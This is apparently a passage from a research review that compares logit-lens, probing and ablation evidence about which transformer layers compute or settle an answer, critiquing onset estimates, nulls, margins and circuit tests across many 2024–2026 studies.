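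Erasure gives a better idea of how much a layer's readable information matters, but it doesn't show where the damage peaks, because Jiang ran it at only one layer per model. The sweep across depth used single-direction ablation, which the same paper shows doesn't test whether the model needs the information. We therefore don't know whether the gap between layers 11 and 7 would remain if the sweep used erasure.

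### Typos and restored states

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* added typos, scanning errors and similar noise to prompts, and found that restoring a layer's state tended to work less well in the layers where the noise had moved the state further. The rank correlation across layers between how far the state moved and how well restoring it worked ranged from −0.72 to −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. Restoring the state worked best in the early layers, with peaks at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama.

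These correlations rest on little independent evidence, because neighbouring layers have similar values. The paper estimates that each model's layers amount to only three to five independent observations. With five, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.88 to reach the 5% level in an ordinary test, so the reported p-values of less than 0.001 are hard to accept. A third model, Gemma-2-9B, had a positive correlation of 0.39. The paper sets that result aside because restoring every layer at once recovered only 60% of Gemma's failed answers, which suggests that the patching didn't work properly in that model.

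The reading is also a poor substitute for an onset, because how far a typo moves a state doesn't show whether the state contains a readable answer. The study is more relevant to Hase and colleagues' question. It trained small add-on modules to repair the damage from noisy prompts, and on maths problems the modules worked worst in the layers that the diagnostics pointed to. The paper argues that a module in an early layer disrupts later computation that had been working.

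### Magnitudes, objects and brackets

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found that the spacing between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's internal states for different numbers was close to logarithmic, most clearly at layer 23. Cacioli then gave the model comparisons such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight" and shifted its state along a direction that tracks size. These shifts changed the answer probabilities 4.07 times as much as shifts along random directions at layer 5, but only 1.22 times as much at layer 23.

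The gap was much smaller in Mistral, with ratios of 2.85 at layer 13 and 2.29 at layer 22. Even at Llama's layer 5, the average change in probability was 0.028. Cacioli ran this analysis after the planned version had failed. It used a single direction fitted to 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many other directions would have fitted equally well. The paper gives the shift at Llama's layer 23 as 0.001 in one place and 0.011 in another, and only the larger figure fits the reported ratio. Cacioli also read out the numbers in the question, whereas an onset concerns the answer.

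In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes in an image. They copied the state of one object from a two-object image into the same object in a one-object image. In the middle layers, this changed the model's count from 1 to 2, even though probes could barely read the total from those states. In the final layers, probes read the total from object states with over 90% accuracy, but copying those states no longer changed the count. They reported the same general pattern over 20 image pairs.

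The architecture explains part of this mismatch. Vision transformers of this kind predict from a separate summary token, so an object's state can affect the prediction only if later attention reads it. After the last layer, it has no effect, however clearly it shows the answer. The same limitation applies in a language model to every position except the one that predicts the next token. Probes could read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the prediction only near the end, probably because attention kept updating it from the rest of the image.

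*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) compared variables more than layers. Its two-layer models had to close each bracket with the matching type. Probes could decode nesting depth and the distance between brackets, but removing the corresponding directions had almost no effect. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

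Jiang's refit check is a reason for caution here, because removing a few directions may have left depth and distance readable elsewhere in the state. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that these variables help compute the attention pattern. Reading and intervention agreed very well on the critical step, which was the second layer's attention. In their main models, that layer put at least about 98% of its attention on the matching bracket. Patching before the attention step recovered none of the lost accuracy, and patching after it recovered all of it. A similar model trained on subject–verb agreement gave the same patching result. Both tasks depend on retrieving one earlier token, which makes the critical step unusually easy to find.

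### Scores that predict damage

The best evidence that a reading can predict damage comes from Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. Their method, UNPACK, scores each attention head, MLP and the starting embedding by how strongly its write affects what later components receive. If a component writes c and a later MLP multiplies its input by the matrix W_up, the score for that pair is

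score = ‖c · W_up‖

For a later attention head, the score is how much c makes the head's attention scores vary between positions. Each component gets two totals, one summed over all later MLPs and one over all later heads.

To test these totals, they took Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, removed one component's write from the input of every later attention layer or every later MLP, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within a layer, removing higher-scoring components tended to hurt prediction more, with average rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. Pooling components from all layers gave correlations between 0.67 and 0.95, so the scores also matched the damage well across layers.

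The agreement is partly expected. Apart from normalisation, removing c from the MLP's input changes the MLP's internal scores by exactly c · W_up. The score therefore largely measures how much the ablation disturbs the MLP, and larger disturbances usually do more damage. A size-matched null is needed to tell how much of the correlation this explains, but Chen and colleagues don't report one. They also tested only five components per layer and picked them to cover the range of scores, which makes a clear ranking more likely.

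UNPACK's scores also measure a component's effect through later layers, which IG-Lens leaves out by design. The ablation keeps the component's direct path to the readout and cuts only what later attention or MLPs receive from it. UNPACK's success therefore doesn't support IG-Lens, though it does suggest that a score is more likely to predict ablation damage if it accounts for later layers.

A second use of UNPACK, closer to an attribution, starts with the logit of the answer and traces credit backwards through the network. In GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John, the traced routes agreed well with earlier patching experiments except at the first layer, layer 0, where heads received a lot of credit on every prompt, even those without the task.

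Chen and colleagues ran the same analysis on control prompts with three different names, so that no name repeated. A layer-3 head that detects repeated names supplied 4.4% of the credit reaching the heads that suppress the repeated name on the original prompts, but only 0.2% on the controls. One layer-0 head supplied 13.9% on the original prompts and 14.4% on the controls. Chen and colleagues suggest that the layer-0 heads act like a constant added on every prompt.

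A component that receives constant credit can still be relevant, and the earlier research linked two of the layer-0 heads to detecting repeated names. But if layer 0 adds much the same thing on every prompt, zero ablation should do a lot of damage and mean ablation should do little. Chen and colleagues didn't run that comparison. Before treating a large layer-0 share as part of how the model finds the answer, researchers should at least run the attribution method on prompts that don't involve the task.

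### The logit lens and patching in late layers

Two studies compared the logit lens with patching, so they are more relevant to IG-Lens. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied what happens when a prompt forbids the obvious answer, for example by asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with layers numbered 0 to 27.

In the logit lens, the forbidden word had almost no probability up to layer 21 and emerged between layers 22 and 27. On prompts where the model would otherwise have been very likely to use the word, the cases where it obeyed and disobeyed separated in these layers. The word's probability peaked around layer 25 and ended at 0.22 when the model obeyed, but kept rising to 0.86 when it disobeyed.

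On 250 prompts, Rana then replaced the state at the answer position with the state from a run without the prohibition. Up to layer 17, this changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. When the model had obeyed, the replacement raised that probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. When the model had disobeyed, the replacement lowered that probability by up to 0.15, apparently because naming the word in the prohibition had often made the word more likely.

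The lens and the patches both point to the late layers, but this is partly a result of how patching works. Replacing the state after the last layer with the one from the run without the prohibition must reproduce that run's output, so the effect of 0.38 there is the average difference between the two runs. A patch at an early layer can have less effect because attention can still bring information about the prohibition back from the prompt in later layers.

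In the layers in between, patches at layers 20 to 23 lowered the probability by 0.05 to 0.14 when the model disobeyed, so the prohibition was already affecting the state around the layer where the forbidden word became readable, or slightly before. Replacing only a layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10, so no single layer's attention at that position accounted for the whole effect.

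Rana's results also show that coding errors can easily affect such a comparison. The first version of the paper normalised the last state twice, a mistake that users of Nguyen's script may also make. The patching runs in that version also reused a stored state that earlier patches had changed. Rana reran every experiment for the corrected version.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight worked examples that were all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models answered "cat" almost every time. One was Llama-3.2-1B, the base version of the model in Nguyen's Hanoi example, which has 16 layers, numbered from 0. The logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on nearly every item at layers 9 to 11, but on none by layer 14. When the labels were balanced, it still ranked "dog" higher 49% of the time at the end of the network.

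To test which layers caused the switch, Liu replaced attention outputs with those from prompts with correct, balanced labels. Layer 14 had the largest effect of any single layer, which fits the lens, but it closed only 6.7% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt. The five best layers together closed 89%, and three of them (7, 9 and 10) come before the lens shows any switch. If the effects were additive, five layers could have closed at most 34%, so the layers must interact, perhaps because the others compensate when only one changes. Liu presents this as agreement between the lens and patching. The two methods do agree on layer 14, but patching only that layer would have missed most of the effect.

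Liu's experiments on Pythia-1B show that the answer can depend on the intervention. Direct logit attribution gave the most credit for "cat" to a head in layer 10. When heads were patched one at a time, that head also had the largest effect, closing 16.7% of the gap. But setting the most credited heads to zero didn't bring "dog" back, and it made the model worse on balanced prompts. Liu suggests that other heads take over when these are missing.

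In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) found sets of 1 to 12 attention heads in Pythia-410M whose removal eliminated 66% to 92% of the model's response to a change in how often two symbols appeared in the prompt. Removing random sets from the same layers eliminated only about 2% to 7%. But the researchers used attribution only to shortlist 192 of the 384 heads, then chose among those using ablation and patching. Heads chosen this way should have large ablation effects, so the result is little evidence that attribution alone would have found them.

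### Why the results differ

| Study | What the researchers read | What they disturbed | What they compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang | The answer, with a probe | One direction in the state | Layers | Not on brackets; yes on two other tasks in Pythia-160M |
| *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* | How far noise moves the state | The whole state | Layers | No |
| Cacioli | The spacing of numbers | One direction in the state | Two layers per model | No in Llama; unclear in Mistral |
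| Huang and Chang | The count, with a probe | The state of selected image tokens | Layers | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Nesting depth, distance and attention | A few directions, or one attention link | Mainly variables | Only for attention |
| Chen and colleagues | A write's effect on later inputs | That write, at those inputs | Components within a layer and across layers | Yes |
| Rana | The forbidden word, with the logit lens | The whole state at one position | Layers | Yes, partly by construction |
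| Liu | Which label leads, with the logit lens | Attention outputs | Layers | Roughly |

The split is probably due in part to differences in what the researchers read. Several of the mismatches involve a property of the input, such as a number's size or a bracket's depth. The residual stream can keep such a property readable long after the model has used it, so the layer where it is most readable needn't be the one that matters. The logit lens reads the output, which becomes readable late almost by definition. But this can't explain the whole split, because Jiang's probes also read the answer, and on brackets they still peaked above the layer where ablation did the most damage.

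How well the two sets of layers match also depends on how a study disturbs the model. Removing one direction can leave the answer in the rest of the state, while replacing the whole state at the answer position favours late layers. UNPACK matches its disturbance to its reading more closely than the other studies do, and it also has the best agreement between the two sets of layers.

UNPACK's correlations were nearly as high when it pooled all the layers, so its success doesn't seem to come from comparing components within a layer. No study varies the reading, the disturbance and the type of comparison one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

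None of them tests the IG-Lens onset either. Liu's experiment comes closest, since it uses nearly the same model as Nguyen and applies the logit lens and patching to the same prompts. But it measures which of two labels ranks higher, rather than when the answer's probability crosses half its final value. It also replaces only the attention outputs, not everything a layer adds to the residual stream.

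## Which results would refute an onset estimate?

Nguyen writes that a negative ablation result would be an easy way to falsify the claim behind an onset estimate, but it isn't obvious which claim that is. The onset is defined by what the readout can decode after each layer, while the ablation test identifies which layer the model can't do without. A result about one is evidence about the other only under an extra assumption, which can be false even when both measurements are correct.

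### The linking assumption

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call premises like this identification assumptions. They argue that anyone making a causal claim about a model's internals should list these assumptions and test at least one. None of the ten interpretability papers they audited had a section on such assumptions, and eight fully or partly treated a measured effect, such as ablation damage, as if it established the mechanism. They chose the papers deliberately, so these counts can't show how common the problem is. Their list of what probing studies assume is still useful here: the relevant information sits in a small part of the network, the ablation removes all of it, and the change in behaviour reflects only that information.

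How much an onset test has to assume depends on what onset means:

- **Readable by L\*.** This predicts nothing about ablation unless we also assume that the layer that makes the answer readable is the one that produced it. In toy network B, that assumption was false.
- **Computed at L\*.** This predicts damage at L\* if no other layer supplies the same answer and later layers don't restore it.
- **Depended on at L\*.** This needs the least, because damage beyond that of a size-matched null is more or less what dependence means.

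People often attach a further claim to "readable", which is that the prediction is settled by L\* and later layers only refine it. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, gives an exact definition of when a prediction becomes stable. If ŷ^(k) is the class that a 24-layer model predicts after layer k, the stabilisation depth is

s = min{ℓ : ŷ^(k) = ŷ^(23) for all k ≥ ℓ}

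The study calls this quantity "retrospective". It records that the top answer didn't change after layer s in one run, but not whether the later layers were needed to keep it on top. If the answer is settled at L\* in the causal sense, removing a layer above L\* won't change the top answer, which ablation can test.

### Six possible outcomes

Ablation doesn't test whether the answer is readable by layer L\*, so the table omits that claim. "Exceeds the null" means the ablation does more damage than a size-matched null at the same layer.

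| Result | Settled by L\* | Computed at L\* | Depended on most at L\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Damage peaks at L\* and exceeds the null | Supported if no layer above L\* exceeds its null | Supported, though L\* may only pass the answer on | Supported |
| (b) Damage peaks at an earlier layer | Untouched | Untouched if L\* also exceeds its null, weakened if not | Refuted |
| (c) Damage peaks at a later layer and exceeds the null | Refuted if the answer changes | Untouched if L\* also exceeds its null, weakened if not | Refuted |
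| (d) The same layer is worst for every token | As in (b) or (c), depending on where that layer is | Untouched | True only for tokens whose onset happens to be that layer |
| (e) No single layer matters, but a group does | Refuted if the whole group is above L\* | Open, since L\* may be one of several sources | Refuted for L\* alone |
| (f) Nothing exceeds the null | Weakly supported | Open | Refuted only if the test could have detected damage |

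An earlier peak is the easiest result to over-interpret. The model has to recognise "Vietnam" before it can look up the capital, so ablating an early layer could cause the largest drop even if layer 6 does the lookup. To count against the claim that layer 6 computes the answer, the drop from ablating layer 6 itself would have to be small.

A later peak is more serious, but a 50% threshold allows some damage from ablating layers above the onset. "H" has its onset at layer 15, and layer 16 still adds about 28 points, so losing those points when layer 16 is ablated is consistent with the estimate. If ablating a layer above the onset makes another token the top prediction, the prediction wasn't settled at the onset.

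Khan, P and Shaik (2026) give a clear case of (e) in *Deneb-Vritra*. They studied Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses among options, each with a name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version followed the name on 66.9% of 320 questions. They then stopped the token where the model scores each option from attending to that option's name, in layers 14 to 17 only. The name-following rate fell to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original names barely changed (90.3% before, 90.0% after). No single attention head changed the name-following rate by more than 8.8 points. This is good evidence for a four-layer band, but an onset estimate of "layer 15" would be more precise than the experiment supports.

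The same study shows how (f) can mislead. Models trained with scrambled names still read the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them. When Khan and colleagues blocked the descriptions, these models followed the name on 56–58% of questions. Another version of Laya, trained this way, followed the name on only 11.2% of questions with nothing blocked and on 4.7% with the name blocked. That small drop could wrongly suggest that the model had mostly stopped reading names.

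A null result therefore needs a positive control, a case where the same test should show an effect. Kousar and Zia ran one for a different intervention, freezing the input-dependent part of a Mamba block. Freezing any single block of their image classifier lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 points. When they applied the same code to all the blocks of a language model that had to copy random tokens, its copying accuracy fell from 19% to zero. This shows that the freezing does remove something, and that the small effect in the image classifier isn't due to a coding failure.

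### What a failed test leaves standing

Suppose ablating layer 15 barely affects "H". Layer 15 still has its 70 points, because the calculation doesn't use the ablated run. The failed test shows that we can't infer the layer's causal role from its share.

Nguyen's paper defends the onset as "a statement about readout, not about downstream routing", but its main proposed test is about downstream effects. If the estimate fails that test, it is legitimate to keep only the claim about readout, though the estimate then no longer gives anyone a reason to edit or steer the model at layer 15.

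### When self-repair becomes an excuse

A researcher might also defend a failed estimate by saying that L\* matters but later layers compensated for its ablation. This is sometimes true, but it is a valid defense only if it predicts something the researcher can measure.

One check is to examine the readout after each layer of the ablated run. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), another study of tabular models, plots performance this way after skipping a layer. In some cases, performance drops right after the skipped layer and then recovers, which the study interprets as self-repair. In one of the models, performance typically doesn't recover when an early layer is skipped.

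Skipping the onset layer L\* always lowers the readout at that layer by exactly L\*'s share, because the state stays as it was after the previous layer. Only the later recovery is informative, and it can happen without self-repair. Suppose the target's log-odds are −1 before L\*, L\* adds 3, and later layers add 6, for a total of 8. L\* raises the probability from 27% to 88%, so its share is 61 points. Without L\*, the later layers still add 6, and the total is 5. The final probability falls only from 99.97% to 99.3%, although no later layer has responded to the ablation. The log-odds still fall by the full 3. If self-repair caused the recovery, the later layers' contributions would change, and more of the damage would appear when the researcher held those layers at their ordinary outputs.

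It may be possible to identify the likely compensators before ablating anything. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which their core neurons write with the directions that later units read. The closer the match, the more strongly the later unit tended to respond to the core's signal, with a rank correlation of 0.73 over 81 units. The match doesn't indicate whether a unit will oppose the signal or pass it on, and it correlates about as strongly with the unit's effect in the ordinary run. It is still enough to list candidates in advance and check whether they are the ones that respond.

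A researcher might similarly explain away damage at a layer where the onset estimate doesn't predict it by saying that the ablation produced abnormal activations. If that is right, the damage should shrink when the replacement is closer to what the layer normally writes, and a size-matched null should do about as much harm. The explanation is wrong if ablating layer 14 does the most damage under zero, mean and resample ablation, and does more damage than its null. A researcher who would dismiss damage at layer 14 as an artefact should run the same checks on damage at L\*, even though that damage supports the estimate.

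According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a falsifiable claim of this kind requires a stable causal unit, predictable intervention effects and clear criteria for success or failure. An onset estimate doesn't have a stable unit if the researcher widens it from one layer to two, and then to a band, as each test fails. Moving to a band is fine if the researcher then tests that band on new prompts.

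### Simple rivals

Passing a test may be only weak evidence for an onset estimate if a simpler rule would also pass. The most important one to rule out is predicting the same layer for every token. Suppose that in a 16-layer model, excluding the last layer, the estimated onset is the layer whose ablation does the most damage for 40% of tokens. Guessing at random among the other 15 layers would be right for about 7%. But if ablating layer 2 does the most damage for 60% of tokens, always predicting layer 2 is more accurate than the estimate, even though it ignores the token.

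In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) disabled each layer of a 30-layer model in turn and measured perplexity on ten sentences. Disabling layer 11 multiplied perplexity by about 635, and disabling layer 10 by about 100. For 20 of the layers, perplexity rose by less than 30%. In a model with this profile, disabling layer 11 would probably do the most damage for nearly any token.

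These figures need caution because Wietrzykowski replaced each layer's weights with the average of its neighbours' weights, so the layer still writes something, possibly something harmful. The first and last layers have an increase of exactly 0.0% and the label "redundant", but the formula doesn't apply to them because each has only one neighbour. Adding noise to the last layer's weights raised perplexity from 22.6 to 1,289, which strongly suggests that the layer isn't redundant.

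Which layer ranks highest can also depend on the ranking method. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) compares several methods. In some of its rankings, layer 0 is always near the top and the other leading layers vary with the task. In another, based on fine-tuning updates to Qwen3-8B, the last three layers rank highest for most tasks. The fixed rival should therefore be the layer that causes the most damage on the pilot set when ablated in the same way as in the onset test. If the onset does worse than this rival, the within-layer comparison (d_L) can still show whether onsets carry any information about how tokens differ.

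The rival lens-crossing onset can differ from Nguyen's signed onset only on tokens whose probability crosses the threshold and later drops back below it. At the 50% threshold, none of the eight tokens in the Hanoi example does this at the listed layers, so both rules give the same layer for all eight. Nguyen also proposes checking whether onset correlates with how hard a token is to predict, and whether it does so more strongly than the lens crossing. Here too, only tokens on which the rules disagree can favour one over the other, so it would be sensible to count them before running anything.

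### Margins and inconclusive results

A non-significant difference between the onset layer and a comparison layer doesn't refute the estimate, because the test may have used too few tokens. To be able to refute it, the researcher has to decide before the test how large a difference the claim requires.

Suppose the margin is 0.5 in log-odds. The quantity of interest is how much more damage the onset layer does than the comparison layer, after subtracting each layer's null. Here are three possible 90% intervals for it:

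- **0.8 to 1.6.** The estimate passes.
- **−0.9 to 1.9.** The difference isn't significant, but it could easily be larger than 0.5, so the result is inconclusive.
- **0.1 to 0.4.** The difference is significantly above zero, but the estimate fails because the difference is smaller than the claim requires.

An equivalence test applies the same reasoning on both sides of zero, treating an effect as negligible if its 90% interval lies entirely between −X and +X. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Kousar and Zia tested their content effects this way, with X = 0.10 percentage points. In the largest MambaVision model, the pooled effect was +0.037 points. Its 95% interval excludes zero and its 90% interval (+0.016 to +0.058) lies inside the margin, so the effect is both statistically significant and negligible by their standard. For Swin-T, the interval (+0.02 to +0.12) extends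 slightly past the margin.

The choice of margin needs a reason. In Kousar and Zia's smallest model, the damage from the same null on one block typically ranged over 0.17 points across ten shuffles, so they treat an effect below 0.10 as smaller than the null's variation. This 0.10 margin is also about 30% of that model's average damage per block. They added a relative margin later, at a reviewer's request, and label it descriptive. An onset test could likewise base its margin on how much the null's damage varies between shuffles in the pilot set.

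*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that setting a threshold in advance prevents a claim that misses it from being replaced, unnoticed, by a weaker one. It credits such thresholds with three of its most useful results, including the finding that attribution patching ran opposite to the measured effects near the end of training. Khan and colleagues also wrote down their predictions, and 9 of the 12 they could score failed. They had expected Laya to read option names in the first third of its layers but found the effect in the middle. A depth claim should be refuted this way, by comparing the stated location with the measured one, so that there is no argument about which analysis to believe.

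Without such commitments, a researcher may be able to support either an early or a late onset by choosing the analysis afterwards. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran 7,561 defensible variants of a circuit analysis on one model and one task. About 48% credited early layers, 44% late layers and the rest middle layers. From those shares, two variants picked at random would credit different depths 57% of the time.

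### Ten couplets in Gemma

Jacopin (2026) claims in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that small transformers commit to an answer early and that no later layer corrects it. Part of the evidence is a layer-skipping test of rhyming in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, numbered from 0. Each condition has ten couplets, and the intervals in the table are calculated from the counts.

| Layers skipped | Couplets that rhymed | 95% interval for the rhyme rate |
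|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| 5–9 | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |
| 22–25 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| 24–25 | 8 of 10 | 44–97% |

Jacopin concludes that skipping layers 22 to 25 destroys rhyming, so those layers are necessary for commitment.

Chance could easily explain the drop from the baseline. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.47 for 0 of 10 against 2 of 10. The low baseline is a bigger problem than the number of couplets. Elsewhere in the paper, Gemma rhymes 78% of the time with suitable prompts, and a fall from 8 of 10 to 0 of 10 would give p below 0.001. The table shows that same fall between skipping layers 24–25 (8 of 10) and skipping layers 22–25 (0 of 10). This is the best-supported difference in the experiment, and it suggests that layers 22 and 23 matter when the last two are missing. Jacopin didn't test skipping only layers 22 and 23.

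General disruption is harder to exclude. The model rhymed in 7 of 10 couplets without layers 5 to 9, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that skipping four or five layers always prevents rhyming. But the model could be unusually sensitive to losing its last layers, or skipping them could have made the text incoherent. The experiment didn't test random groups of the same number of layers or measure the fluency of these couplets.

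The choice of layers also makes two of the four conditions circular. Layers 22 to 25 are the last four, so if skipping them passes the residual stream through unchanged, the model writes each word from the logit lens at layer 21. Skipping only layers 24 and 25 likewise gives the logit lens at layer 23. The contrast between 0 and 8 rhymes therefore shows that text read out after layer 23 often rhymes, while text read out after layer 21 doesn't. This is a finding about readability, and even if we treat it as evidence about commitment, it puts the commitment more than four-fifths of the way through the network, which is not early.

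Jacopin's paper calls its division of Gemma into stages preliminary, because the test didn't skip layers 10–16 or 17–21 separately. It also concedes that irrevocability might instead arise because transformers generally refine a confident prediction without reversing it, whatever the task. An appendix tests this by making Gemma favour "around" and then injecting a feature for "back" at layers 23 to 25. Even at twice the strength of the original push, "back" reached a probability of only 0.001%, while "around" rose from 46% to 51%.

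The rival explanation predicts the same outcome, so this result doesn't exclude it. The paper also counts the result as evidence that an attention head in layer 21 didn't respond to the correction. But the correction was injected at layers 23 to 25, which run after layer 21, so the head couldn't have responded within the same forward pass. A useful control would be to inject "back" at the same three layers when the model has no prior commitment. If that failed too, the injection would be too weak.

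In a larger experiment in the same paper, Jacopin replaced the states at the words naming a fact's subject in Llama 3.2 1B with states from a different subject. Doing this in layers 0 to 3 changed the prediction in 134 of 596 cases, and doing it in layers 12 to 15 changed none. Jacopin concludes that the decision is irrevocable by layer 12. But the intervention changes only the subject's position, so the result shows only that the last layers no longer need to read from there. The information may have moved to the final position, where layers 12 to 15 could still be computing the answer. With 596 cases, the weak point is the linking assumption rather than chance, so more data wouldn't help.

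### Formal tests of circuit claims

Researchers who study circuits, the small subnetworks thought to carry out particular tasks, have developed more formal tests. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis as a statement about which activations one can resample from other inputs without changing the model's behaviour, then resamples them to check. This method suits the claim that a prediction is settled because it tests where changes should do no damage, whereas an onset test usually predicts where damage will occur. If the later layers don't help choose "Hanoi" after layer 12, a researcher should be able to replace layer 13's write with its write on the question about Japan and still get "Hanoi".

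Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests: a circuit should perform as well as the full model, removing it should leave nothing that helps with the task, and it should contain no unnecessary connections. Two artificial circuits passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, one passed two tests, another passed one, and the other two, including the circuit for the task with Mary and John, passed none.

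The tests of performance and of complete removal have the same problem as non-significant differences. A circuit passes them when the data don't show a discrepancy, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these tests miss a real discrepancy.

Shi and colleagues also used less strict tests that compare a circuit with random ones. Removing each of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But when the replacement activations came from a similar prompt, removing the whole model did less damage than removing either of two of the circuits. This didn't happen with zero ablation. They conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit, and the same caution applies to an onset layer.

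The two artificial circuits could also help to calibrate onset tests. They come from transformers that the program Tracr compiles from code, so the layer that performs each step is known in advance. A researcher could first run the lens, the ablations and the nulls on such a model and see which of them find the right layer. If a method missed it, researchers would need a good explanation before trusting that method on "Hanoi". Finding the right layer wouldn't guarantee that the method works in Llama, whose states are much messier.
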